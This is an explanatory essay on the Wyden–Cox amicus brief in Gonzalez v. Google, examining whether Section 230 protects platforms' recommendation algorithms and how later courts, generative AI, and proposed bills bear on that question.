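# The Wyden–Cox Brief in Gonzalez v. Google: Does Section 230 Cover Recommendation Algorithms?

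## The law, the lawsuit and the two authors

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields websites and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. *Gonzalez v. Google*, which the US Supreme Court heard in February 2023, was the first case in which the Court agreed to interpret Section 230. The family of a student killed by terrorists in Paris sued Google for damages, alleging that YouTube's software had recommended the terrorists' videos to its users. Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, filed a brief supporting Google. They argued that the law protects a platform that recommends a video just as it protects one that only hosts it, provided that someone else made the video and the lawsuit treats the platform as the video's publisher. The Court's May 2023 decision did not resolve this question, and lower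 courts have since disagreed about it.

### Two libel suits in New York

American libel law had long divided those who pass on other people's words into publishers and distributors (Rozenshtein, 2024, *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*). A publisher, such as a newspaper, can owe damages for a defamatory letter that it printed carelessly, even if nobody on the staff knew the letter was false. A distributor, such as a bookseller or a newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that what it sold was defamatory. In the early 1990s, two courts in New York had to decide which class an online service belonged to.

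CompuServe, one of the large early services, carried an electronic newsletter called Rumorville on one of its forums, and the company behind a competing newsletter sued it for libel. Judge Leisure (1991), in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.*, granted CompuServe summary judgment, ending the claim against it without a trial. According to the Digital Media Law Project's account of the reasoning, CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before its author uploaded it, and had no more editorial control over the newsletter than a library, bookstore or newsstand would have. That made it a distributor, and it had not known of the statements.

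Prodigy lost because it had moderated its message boards. An unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "major criminal fraud". Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It ran software that screened every post for offensive language, and it let volunteers and contractors called Board Leaders delete posts that broke its guidelines. Prodigy told the court that nobody could review all 60,000 new messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995) still held it to be a publisher. Ain agreed with the CompuServe ruling and thought that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, but reached a different result here because of Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

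The ruling made a service that removed nothing legally safer than one that removed some things and missed others. Ain had considered this objection and answered that customers would pay enough for a supervised service to cover the added legal risk. Few in the industry were reassured. Ain's was only a state trial court, but within days AOL's general counsel told the *New York Times* of the hope that services would not have to choose between monitoring their boards and accepting liability for them. Ain also remarked that Congress, which was then considering several versions of a Communications Decency Act, might soon override the ruling.

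### What Congress enacted

Cox, a California Republican, and Wyden, an Oregon Democrat then in the House, wrote Section 230. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* describes the provision's aim as undoing *Stratton Oakmont*, a ruling that Cox attacked on the House floor. The House adopted the Cox–Wyden language 420 to 4 on August 4, 1995.

The Senate had meanwhile passed Senator James Exon's very different measure, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. Negotiators from the two chambers kept both measures and put the Cox–Wyden text at the end of Exon's act. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency provisions as a violation of free speech, but Section 230 survived.

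The central sentence of Section 230, which the U.S. Code titles *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, is subsection (c)(1). It says that a provider or user of an interactive computer service must not be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". Subsection (f) defines "interactive computer service" and "information content provider", but not "publisher" or "treated", the words that cause the most difficulty.

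An *interactive computer service*, under (f)(2), is any service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. YouTube qualifies, and so does a public library that offers internet access. An *access software provider*, under (f)(4), supplies software or tools that perform any of a long list of functions, including filtering, screening, picking, choosing, analyzing, displaying, forwarding, searching, organizing and reorganizing content. A company can therefore sort and select what users see and still be eligible to invoke the law. Whether (c)(1) protects it against a suit over the sorting is a separate question.

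An *information content provider*, under (f)(3), is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information. A company can be both an information content provider and an interactive computer service. YouTube is an interactive computer service when it carries a user's video and an information content provider when it posts its own announcement. Section 230(c)(1) covers it only for the user's video.

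Another clause, (c)(2), protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress exempted federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims from Section 230. It did not exempt civil suits for damages under the anti-terrorism statute, so Google could raise Section 230 as a defense against the Gonzalez family's suit.

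### The death of Nohemi Gonzalez and the case against Google

On November 13, 2015, attackers from the Islamic State (ISIS) killed about 130 people in Paris. One of them was Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old student at California State University, Long Beach, who was on an exchange program in France. Her family sued Google, YouTube's owner, under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets victims recover damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance.

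In *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, the family's lawyers, Schnapper, Tolchin and Altman (2023), said the complaint was about *targeted recommendations*. A recommendation is targeted when software picks an item for a particular user because data about that user predict interest in it. The lawyers alleged that YouTube had recommended ISIS recruiting and fundraising videos in the period before the attack. The theory was that these recommendations had helped ISIS find recruits and money, and so had helped it carry out attacks.

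No court ever determined whether this was true. Google moved to dismiss the complaint, and a judge ruling on such a motion assumes the allegations are correct and asks whether the law would permit the suit. As Schnapper and colleagues complained, Google had chosen not to offer any evidence of its recommendation practices. The dispute therefore reached the Supreme Court as an argument about recommendations in general, with nothing in the record about which videos YouTube's software had recommended to whom. The family's lawyers argued that the case should go back to the lower courts to establish the facts unless the justices were ready to hold that Section 230 protects every kind of recommendation.

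The trial court dismissed the suit. On June 22, 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Google, holding that Section 230 barred the claims over recommendations. It followed its earlier decision in a case about an online forum where a user had bought heroin, which treated recommendations and notifications as tools for conveying other people's content rather than content themselves. The family had also alleged that Google shared advertising revenue with ISIS. The court found that Section 230 did not bar that claim, but that the family had not alleged enough to support it. Judge Marsha Berzon joined the ruling because precedent bound her, but urged the full court to reconsider that precedent. Judge Ronald Gould dissented in part.

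The full court declined to rehear the case in January 2022, and the Supreme Court agreed to take it on October 3 of that year. The question before the justices was whether (c)(1) protects a service that makes "targeted recommendations" of other people's content, or limits its liability only when it performs traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to display or withdraw an item. Tatel, Cohen and Schick (2023) reprint the question in their *Brief of Economists as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent*.

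### Who wrote the brief, and for whom

An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The Supreme Court's docket, *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., Petitioners v. Google LLC* (2022), lists 79 of them, 48 supporting Google. Project DISCO's *Fate of Internet May Hang with Supreme Court Case* (2023) lists 19 supporting the family and 11 supporting neither party. The US government filed the remaining brief and asked the Court to set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

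Wyden and Cox filed in support of Google on January 19, 2023, the same day as more than forty others, including Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and the American Civil Liberties Union. Only one other brief for Google came from a lawmaker, former senator Rick Santorum, according to *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) by NetChoice, a trade group of internet companies. Senator Josh Hawley filed in support of the Gonzalez family, and Senator Ted Cruz led a group that supported neither party.

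A law firm, a law school and a Senate office worked together on the brief. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MTO Files Amicus Brief on Behalf of Senator Wyden* (2023) names the firm's team, which included Ginger Anders, the lead lawyer on the filing, and Donald Verrilli, who had been the government's chief Supreme Court advocate under President Obama. Sen. Ron Wyden's *Sen. Wyden and former Rep. Cox Urge Supreme Court To Uphold Precedent* (2023) adds David Dinielli and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School as counsel, and credits a group of Yale students and three of the senator's staff with helping. Wyden and Cox objected to the suit's legal theory, but in the same announcement they called the ISIS videos heinous and said that YouTube's good-faith efforts to detect them had failed.

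### How much the authors' word is worth

American judges mostly do not let the people who wrote a law settle what it means. They interpret the words Congress enacted, and those who look further turn to records from the time, such as committee reports and floor speeches, because the members who voted could have relied on them. Nobody who voted in 1995 or 1996 could have relied on a brief from 2023. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court majority that legislative history from after enactment is a contradiction in terms and not a legitimate tool of interpretation.

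Rozenshtein argues that the views of a law's sponsors are not conclusive evidence of what Congress intended. He was responding to statements Wyden and Cox made before the brief. They had told Jeff Kosseff, a historian of Section 230, that an influential 1997 decision was right to read the law broadly, and in 2020 they filed similar comments with the Federal Communications Commission. The drafting history gives his objection some force. Cox and Wyden had named their bill the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, and a reader can fairly infer from the title what they personally cared about. But Congress did not use that title when it enacted their text at the end of a decency statute, next to criminal penalties that pulled in the opposite direction. The 420 votes for the text were not necessarily votes for everything Cox and Wyden had in mind.

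Google had argued that later Congresses ratified the broad reading by amending the law without disturbing the court decisions. Schnapper and colleagues made a related point in reply, citing Supreme Court precedent that one cannot infer approval from a legislature's failure to act. If the silence of a whole Congress is such weak evidence, the recollections of one sitting and one former member can hardly be stronger. Advocates still cite such recollections, and NetChoice has drawn on three decades of the pair's remarks to explain the law's purpose.

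Wyden and Cox seem to have expected this objection. They argue mainly from the statutory text, dictionary definitions of its terms, the House debate of August 1995 and the conference report, in which the negotiators explained the final bill. Any competent lawyer could have cited the same materials, so the strength of most of the argument doesn't depend on who signed the brief. The main exception is Cox (2022), an essay that the brief cites repeatedly. It appeared in *Section 230*, a retrospective that a research center at Utah State University published in November 2022, a month after the Court took the case. The center also filed its own brief for Google. A skeptical judge would give little weight to any statement about what Congress meant that is supported only by that essay.

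Other people can, however, check claims about the internet in 1996, such as the claim that online companies were already recommending content to users when the law took effect. Rozenshtein, who thinks the statute is ambiguous about recommendations, accepts that recommendation algorithms existed by then and cites a 1992 computer-science article. But he adds that they played nothing like the role they play today.

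Neither Section 230 nor its conference report addresses liability for recommending content, and no other source from 1995 or 1996 fills that gap. The conference report devotes half a page to Section 230. It names overturning *Stratton Oakmont* as one specific purpose, and the rest concerns services that restrict access to objectionable material. Wyden and Cox therefore had to apply general statutory language, and a debate about removing content, to a lawsuit about promoting it. They linked the two by telling the Court that the algorithms that suggest posts a user may want to see are just as important for removing posts nobody should see.

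## Is a recommendation the platform's own content?

Section 230 protects a platform only for information that comes from someone else. YouTube did not make the ISIS videos, so the Gonzalez family and the US government had to argue that a recommendation contained something of YouTube's own. Wyden and Cox answered that it did not, and that YouTube's software does the kind of work Congress meant to protect.

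### Recommendations in the 1990s

Wyden and Cox called the law technology-neutral. They argued that protection depends on who made the content and what the lawsuit seeks, regardless of the tools the platform uses to sort the content. They gave examples from the 1990s: Prodigy grouped its message boards by topic, the search engine Lycos ranked web pages, Amazon suggested books, and DoubleClick chose advertisements to suit the person viewing the page.

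They also relied on the words "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" in (f)(4), which fairly describe a recommendation algorithm. If picking content made a company its co-creator, Congress would have protected such companies in one subsection and removed that protection in another. That is a good reason to think selection alone is not "development". But a company might still send a message of its own by picking content.

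Some of the historical examples resemble modern recommendation algorithms more than others. Prodigy sorted boards by subject and let readers choose which to open, while Lycos compared pages with the words a user had typed. Neither required information about the individual user. Amazon and DoubleClick are closer, since both showed people things they had not asked for. But DoubleClick let advertisers choose an audience by features such as location or type of browser, so people still wrote the rules.

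YouTube's software learns its rules from data. In a 2016 paper, the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described two neural networks that recommended videos without anyone at YouTube having to decide what a particular viewer should see. The first used a person's viewing and search history to cut millions of videos down to a few hundred. The second ranked those few hundred, using past behavior to predict how long the person would watch each one.

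GroupLens, a system for Usenet discussion groups that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 1994, is a better precedent than any of these four. It used scores from readers with similar tastes to predict how much a reader would like an article. Personal recommendations based on user data had therefore existed for about two years when Section 230 became law. But GroupLens was a research project, and it used ratings that readers chose to give, whereas YouTube infers tastes largely from what people watch.

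None of this matters much if Wyden and Cox are right that the law is technology-neutral, because it would then apply to new technology whether or not it resembles the old. Some AI researchers wanted such a rule because they thought a legal line based on the type of algorithm would discourage companies from inventing safer ones. *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies* (2023), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives this warning while also expressing concern about what recommender systems do to people and society.

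### Who made the video

The content condition depends on the definition of an information content provider in (f)(3), which covers anyone responsible for content even "in part". A platform can therefore lose protection for a video that is mostly someone else's work. Wyden and Cox gave "create", "develop" and "responsible" their ordinary senses. Creating content means bringing it into being, and developing it means building on it or changing it. On their reading, a platform is responsible if it contributed to the content itself, but not if it only helped people find it.

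"Develop" is the hardest word to interpret, because it can also mean making something available or usable. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit rejected that broad sense because nearly everything a website does, including running an ordinary search engine, would then count as development, and the law would have nothing left to protect.

Wyden and Cox used the same case to show how a platform can fail the condition. Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people who needed one. To join, users had to disclose their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to select their preferences on the same points from menus. Fair housing groups sued, alleging discrimination. The court held that the site had helped to develop the profiles and contributed to their alleged illegality, because it wrote the questions, supplied the possible answers and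 required users to answer before they could use the service. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

The court also refused to protect the site's search tool and email alerts, which used those answers to decide who saw which listings. That part of the ruling is the closest to a recommendation system, and it shows that sorting other people's content is not always protected. Roommates.com sorted by criteria that were themselves the alleged violation. (The site won in the end: in 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that federal housing law did not govern the choice of a roommate.)

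Wyden and Cox thought YouTube clearly had not helped create or develop the ISIS videos. Other people uploaded finished videos, and YouTube added nothing to them. Its algorithm treated ISIS videos the same way as all others, and its policies banned ISIS material. The first point is the strongest, because it bears directly on the words "creation or development". The uniform algorithm only partly distinguishes YouTube from Roommates.com, because software that favors whatever holds attention can apply one rule to every video and still recommend some kinds far more often than others. The ban is weaker evidence, because it shows what YouTube wanted users to upload, and Wyden and Cox admitted that the company had failed to enforce it.

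### "You will enjoy this"

The government agreed that YouTube does not become a video's co-creator by recommending it, but argued that the recommendation itself is YouTube's own content. In its view, when YouTube shows someone a video they did not ask for, it also tells them something like "you will enjoy this". Section 230 does not protect YouTube for that statement, because YouTube made it, even though ISIS made the video. By this reasoning, the family could sue over the recommendation but not over YouTube's failure to take the video down, and they would still have to prove that recommending the video broke the anti-terrorism law.

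Wyden and Cox replied that every choice about display carries a message of this kind. Placing one post above another implies that it is more worth reading, and leaving a post up after review implies that it is acceptable. If these messages were the platform's own content, a plaintiff could restate almost any suit about hosting or ordering posts as a suit about an implied message. Section 230 would no longer protect the choices that Congress wanted platforms to be free to make.

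Wyden and Cox conceded that a platform has no protection for its own content. If YouTube had written a caption praising an ISIS video, their test would not cover the caption, because it would be YouTube's. But they disputed that placement without any words is a separate piece of information. They also limited their claim to algorithms like the one in the case, and in footnote 3 they took no view on algorithms that work differently. A system that a company had deliberately tuned to favor extremist videos might be an example.

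The reply works well against the government's argument as its lawyers framed it, but a court could still draw a line, for instance between what people search for and what a platform shows them unprompted. Another difficulty for the government is that "you will enjoy this" is harmless by itself, and may well have been true of the viewers who saw it. The recommendation could only have helped ISIS because of what was in the video. But a claim for aiding terrorists does not require a harmful statement. Someone who introduces a recruiter to a likely recruit has helped the recruiter, even if the introduction was accurate.

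### TikTok and the First Amendment

The Supreme Court left this argument unresolved in 2023. In 2024 it decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, a First Amendment challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. Section 230 was not at issue, but the majority said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide which posts a feed will show and in what order, even if algorithms carry out those decisions.

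Within two months, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, had applied *Moody* to Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which encourages viewers to choke themselves on camera. TikTok's algorithm, which tailors each feed to the user's demographics and past behavior, had recommended videos of the challenge to the girl. The court reasoned that, under *Moody*, a platform's curated feed is its own expression. Because Section 230 covers only information from others, the court concluded that it did not cover TikTok's recommendations. The court limited its ruling to videos that TikTok had promoted unasked, and suggested that the answer might differ if the girl had found the video through a search.

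Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) dismisses this reasoning as "pure poppycock". The reasoning is weak where it moves from the First Amendment to Section 230. A newspaper's choice of readers' letters is its own expression, in the sense that the government may not dictate it, but each letter is still the work of the reader who wrote it. The law can consistently protect the editor's choice under the First Amendment and treat the letter as someone else's information under Section 230.

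*Anderson* is also open to the objection Wyden and Cox raised against the government. The Court in *Moody* treated both the decision to show or exclude a post and the ordering of posts as expressive. If expressive choices are first-party content under Section 230, a platform that removes some posts and keeps others could lose protection for those it keeps. The Third Circuit's exception for searches avoids part of this problem, but *Moody* provides no basis for that exception. The *Moody* majority also expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave, without regard to content standards. A feed that only predicts what a child will watch might be one of those.

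### The Buffalo lawsuits

In July 2025, New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, refused to follow *Anderson* in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). In May 2022, a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and others, alleging that the companies had helped radicalize him by designing their platforms to promote extreme content and compulsive use. The trial judge let the suits proceed, but the Appellate Division reversed, holding that Section 230 barred them.

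The majority added that the plaintiffs would lose even if *Anderson* were right, because Section 230 protects the platform if the algorithm's output is someone else's content, and the First Amendment protects it if the output is the platform's own. The judges called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. This overstates the platform's protection, since the First Amendment does not protect all speech from all lawsuits. Section 230 also lets platforms get many cases dismissed before anyone looks at the evidence, and a First Amendment defense may not. Still, *Anderson* might help plaintiffs little, because arguing that recommendations are the platform's own speech gets them past Section 230 but strengthens the First Amendment defense.

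The plaintiffs appealed to the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, defended the platforms in its *Patterson v Meta 230 Brief* (2026), arguing that algorithms, including those that use machine learning, carry out people's editorial judgments. The court upheld the dismissal by 4 votes to 3 on November 23, 2026, according to Peltz's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). A lawyer for one victim's family said they were assessing their options.

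The majority said little about recommendations. According to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, the short, unsigned majority opinion applied Section 230 only to Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints never specified which of their features were addictive. Meta, Google and Reddit won on causation because, the majority held, the gunman's crime was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain between the design of their platforms and the deaths. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, wrote that the court's older test of "traditional editorial functions" does little to answer whether the conduct of modern social media platforms counts as one. So the state's highest court neither adopted nor rejected the lower court's answer to *Anderson*.

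### Facebook in Myanmar

The Ninth Circuit, which had ruled for Google in *Gonzalez*, returned to the question in April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. Nelson (2026) wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel. The plaintiffs were Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Military and civilian attacks had driven them from their homes, and they sought at least $150 billion. They alleged that from 2009 Facebook's algorithm had favored whatever drew the most reactions, that hateful posts drew the most, and that people learned from the resulting likes and comments to write more of them.

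The Rohingya plaintiffs made a more ambitious argument than the one in *Gonzalez*. They said that Facebook's design had influenced what users wrote, and so had encouraged the creation of the posts as well as spreading them. Nelson rejected this under the content condition, using the *Roommates.com* test of whether a platform contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Facebook gave people blank boxes and did not tell them what to write. The rewards came from other users and were available for any subject. The complaint did not allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others. Wyden and Cox had made a similar point about YouTube and ISIS. The panel also declined to treat the algorithm as Meta's own message, because it was still bound by the heroin-forum precedent that had decided *Gonzalez*.

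All three judges thought this precedent was wrong. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, wrote that *Anderson* was right and that recommendations "carry an inherent message" attributable to the company that makes them. This is essentially the government's 2023 argument, with *Moody* added in support. Berzon's view is also technology-neutral, since it applies equally whether software tailors a recommendation to one person, software promotes whatever is popular, or an employee picks it by hand. A court can therefore accept Wyden and Cox's point about technology and still rule against the platform.

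Nelson's separate opinion gives more weight to the technology. Nelson described modern recommendation algorithms as opaque and sometimes incomprehensible even to their designers, and wrote that much of what they do does not fit any fair definition of publishing. Nelson read *Moody* as suggesting that a personalized feed is the platform's own content, but acknowledged that speech under the First Amendment and first-party content under Section 230 are separate questions, which the Supreme Court has never reconciled. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had also noted in *Moody* that the Court did not decide whether an algorithm that only maximizes engagement expresses anything.

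For those reasons Nelson wanted the full court to wait for a different case, such as one involving a feed personalized to each user or a platform that boosts posts because of its own views. Footnote 3 seems to leave open the second kind of algorithm. Nelson considered Facebook's 2009 system too primitive and said it was not tailored to users. Berzon disagreed, noting that the complaint alleged recommendations based on users' interests. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, reported in June that Meta was opposing the request. For now, a recommendation can be the platform's own speech in the Third Circuit but someone else's content in the Ninth.

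### Text that an AI writes

Generative AI makes this question harder for platforms, because the company's software composes the words. When the Court heard *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, and that this "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. Gorsuch was treating the (f)(4) words that Wyden and Cox had used to defend recommendations as the limit of what the law protects. He then asked counsel to assume that this was right, so the remark was the premise of a question and decided nothing.

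Wyden and Cox agree with Gorsuch about generative AI. In March 2023 Wyden told the *Washington Post* that Section 230 should not protect tools such as ChatGPT, and that it wasn't "a particularly close call". Cox's reason was the content condition, under which a company that has contributed to creating the content cannot use the law as a defense. When Wyden's office announced the brief, it similarly described the law as ensuring that the person who creates a tweet, blog post or video is the one legally responsible for it. Wyden repeated his position in January 2026, after users prompted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce sexualized images of real people.

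A chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person is an easy case on this view. A search engine that uses AI to summarize web pages is harder, since (f)(4) mentions software that "digests" content. If the summary accurately repeats a false accusation from someone else's page, the company can say that it only digested what another person provided. If the model adds a false detail that wasn't on the page, the company might try to blame the user who typed the request, by analogy with the blank boxes on Facebook. But Facebook's users wrote the posts themselves, while a chatbot's user usually supplies only the request and the model writes the answer. The words "in whole or in part" make it difficult for the company to deny any share in creating that answer.

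## Does a suit over recommendations treat the platform as a publisher?

Section 230(c)(1) bars only lawsuits that treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of someone else's content. Wyden and Cox gave "publisher" its ordinary meaning, someone who makes information public. On their reading, a lawsuit treats a platform as a publisher if the plaintiff seeks to hold it liable for communicating the content, regardless of whether the plaintiff calls the claim libel, negligence or aiding terrorists.

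Wyden and Cox rejected the view that Section 230 covers only defamation, the kind of suit that Prodigy lost, and the text supports them. Subsection (c)(1) refers to "any information" and does not mention defamation. Congress would also have had no reason to exempt federal crimes and intellectual property claims if the law blocked only libel suits.

### Bookings, batteries and a speed filter

Wyden and Cox used three earlier cases to show that their test still allows many suits against platforms. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), two rental sites challenged a city ordinance that barred them from completing bookings for homes missing from the city's registry. The sites said that in practice they would have to take down those listings. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the city because the ordinance regulated bookings. A site could leave every listing up and comply by checking each booking request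 against the registry.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. One of them had opened the filter shortly before. Parents sued, alleging that Snap should have known many users expected a reward for passing 100 miles an hour. Their claim was about a feature Snap had built, and it did not depend on anyone seeing the picture. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap.

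In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a customer was burned when a replacement laptop battery from an outside seller exploded. A California appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because the customer blamed Amazon for its part in selling and delivering the dangerous battery rather than for what the listing said.

The Gonzalez family blamed YouTube for recommending ISIS videos to people the videos might persuade. If the same software had recommended cooking lessons to the same people, the family would have had no reason to sue. Wyden and Cox concluded that the family wanted to hold YouTube liable for communicating the videos, and that Section 230 therefore protected YouTube.

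The test has to be whether the platform's liability depends on what was wrong with other people's content. It cannot be enough that the content played some part in the harm, because that was also true in the Amazon case, where the customer found the battery through a listing.

By that standard, some courts have protected more than the test requires. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a minor sued a dating app that had matched him with adult men nearby, alleging that they abused him. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit because the app could not have prevented such matches without monitoring what users provided. Judge Berzon's concurrence in the Rohingya ruling, *Jane Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw), cites *Grindr* as an example of how far courts have stretched "publisher". The boy's complaint was about being introduced to the men, so it is hard to say what content Grindr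 would have been liable for communicating.

### Hosting, encouraging and introducing

The Gonzalez family argued that YouTube publishes a video when it makes the video available, but does something else when it urges a particular person to watch. The ordinary meaning of "publisher" gives this some support, since the ISIS videos were already public before YouTube recommended them. But a newspaper that reprints a letter from another newspaper also publishes it, even though the letter was already public. And a video may reach nobody until the platform shows it to people, so choosing what to show is a large part of making a video public.

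The R Street Institute, a think tank that signed a brief opposing the family's argument, accused the family of relying on two incompatible theories as the case went on. The family took the first theory from lower-court judges who had dissented or had followed precedent reluctantly. The most influential of them was Robert Katzmann of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

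In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives alleged that Facebook had hosted Hamas's posts and that its software had introduced Hamas supporters to one another. The majority held that Section 230 barred the claims, the first time a federal appeals court had applied the law to civil terrorism suits. Katzmann agreed that the law barred the claims about hosting but dissented over Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and events. He compared Facebook to an acquaintance who studies two writers' work and online activity and then tells one of them that they would get along. He argued that the acquaintance would be acting as a matchmaker rather than as the publisher of the other writer's work.

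The majority answered that publishers have always matched speakers with audiences. A fishing magazine, for example, puts anglers' articles in front of other anglers. This answer works better for videos than for friend suggestions, because a friend suggestion leads the user to a person, while a YouTube recommendation leads to the content that the lawsuit objects to.

Berzon nevertheless applies Katzmann's reasoning to recommended posts and compares the platform to "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". This view contradicts Wyden and Cox's reading, but it is not the law in the Ninth Circuit. The court's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated November 1, does not list the Rohingya suit among the cases a larger panel has agreed to hear.

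### Should a platform be liable for what it knows?

Justice Clarence Thomas raised a broader objection in October 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a dispute between two makers of security software. He argued in a statement accompanying the order that Congress had removed publishers' liability but perhaps not the knowledge-based liability of distributors such as booksellers. Senator Hawley made the same argument in his brief for the Gonzalez family.

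The history supports this argument, because Prodigy lost *Stratton Oakmont* when the court treated it as a publisher rather than a distributor. Thomas also noted that another part of the 1996 act made it a crime to knowingly display indecent material to minors. It would be odd for Congress to punish knowing display in one section and protect knowing distribution in another.

The standard reply comes from *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 Fourth Circuit decision that Wyden and Cox had praised. An anonymous user posted messages that falsely linked Kenneth Zeran to offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, and Zeran said AOL was too slow to remove the messages. The court reasoned that libel law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, so "publisher" in Section 230 covers distributors too. It also warned that if a complaint were enough to expose a service to liability, the service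 would have an incentive to delete whatever anyone complained about.

Distributor liability would also bring back part of the *Stratton Oakmont* problem, because a company that reviews more posts will know about more unlawful ones. A platform that knew about an unlawful video could be liable for hosting it, even if its software had never recommended it. Distributor liability would still have helped the Gonzalez family. It would have removed Google's Section 230 defense, and its knowledge requirement would have added little to their burden because they already had to prove that Google knowingly helped terrorists.

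The Rohingya plaintiffs made this argument too. Writing for the majority, Judge Nelson called it "a distinction without a difference" under the circuit's precedents, but wrote in a separate concurrence that those precedents were wrong and that the old distinction should guide how courts read the law.

### The critics of amplification

Several advocacy groups focused on what recommendations do to people, including the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the sharing of intimate images without consent; the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that filed jointly with Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021. Certpool's copy of the docket, *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC*, shows that all three briefs were filed in the round for the family's supporters and neutral parties. The docket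 marks other briefs from that round as neutral but none of these, so the groups appear to have sided with the family.

Their concern was algorithmic amplification. A post that only a few people would have looked for can reach millions, and software that learns what holds each person's attention may find the people most susceptible to it. This is a serious reason to regulate recommendations, but it is weaker as a reading of the 1996 law, because publishers have always been able to multiply the harm a piece of writing does, and the statute does not base protection on audience size.

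The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, sought a middle position in a brief filed the same day as Wyden and Cox's. According to the institute's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, the brief acknowledged that recommendation algorithms can do harm, but argued that platforms should lose protection only if the algorithms contribute to illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. Platforms would also remain liable for harmful design and engineering decisions that are separable from publishing. This position is close to Wyden and Cox's, but covers design in more detail.

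Mike Masnick raises a practical objection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026). He argues that most of the new suits would fail anyway, because a recommendation is an opinion protected by the First Amendment, and that large companies could afford the long litigation needed to win but small sites could not. His point about cost is persuasive, but his prediction that the suits would fail is too confident, at least for suits that target a platform's design. In March 2026, a month after Masnick wrote, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) reports.

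### Bills to change the law

In 2020 and again in 2021, Representatives Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo tried to write the critics' position into the statute by introducing the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act. The bill was aimed at suits like the Gonzalez family's. It would have removed Section 230 protection from large platforms whose algorithms amplified content connected to certain civil rights violations or to international terrorism.

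Representative Frank Pallone and colleagues proposed a broader bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, in October 2021. It covered personalized recommendations that a platform made knowingly or recklessly and that materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. Neither bill passed. Their sponsors evidently thought existing law protected recommendations, or might, but failed bills are poor evidence of what the Congress that passed Section 230 meant.

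Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act in November 2025. It would require large social media companies to use reasonable care in designing and running their recommendation algorithms to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death. Injured people could sue a company that failed to do so, and Section 230 would not stop them. The bill does not cover search results or chronological feeds. A month later, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 entirely after two years.

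None of these proposals had changed the law by August 2026. That month, in a case about Meta, the Ninth Circuit reviewed the statute's exceptions and listed none for recommendations.

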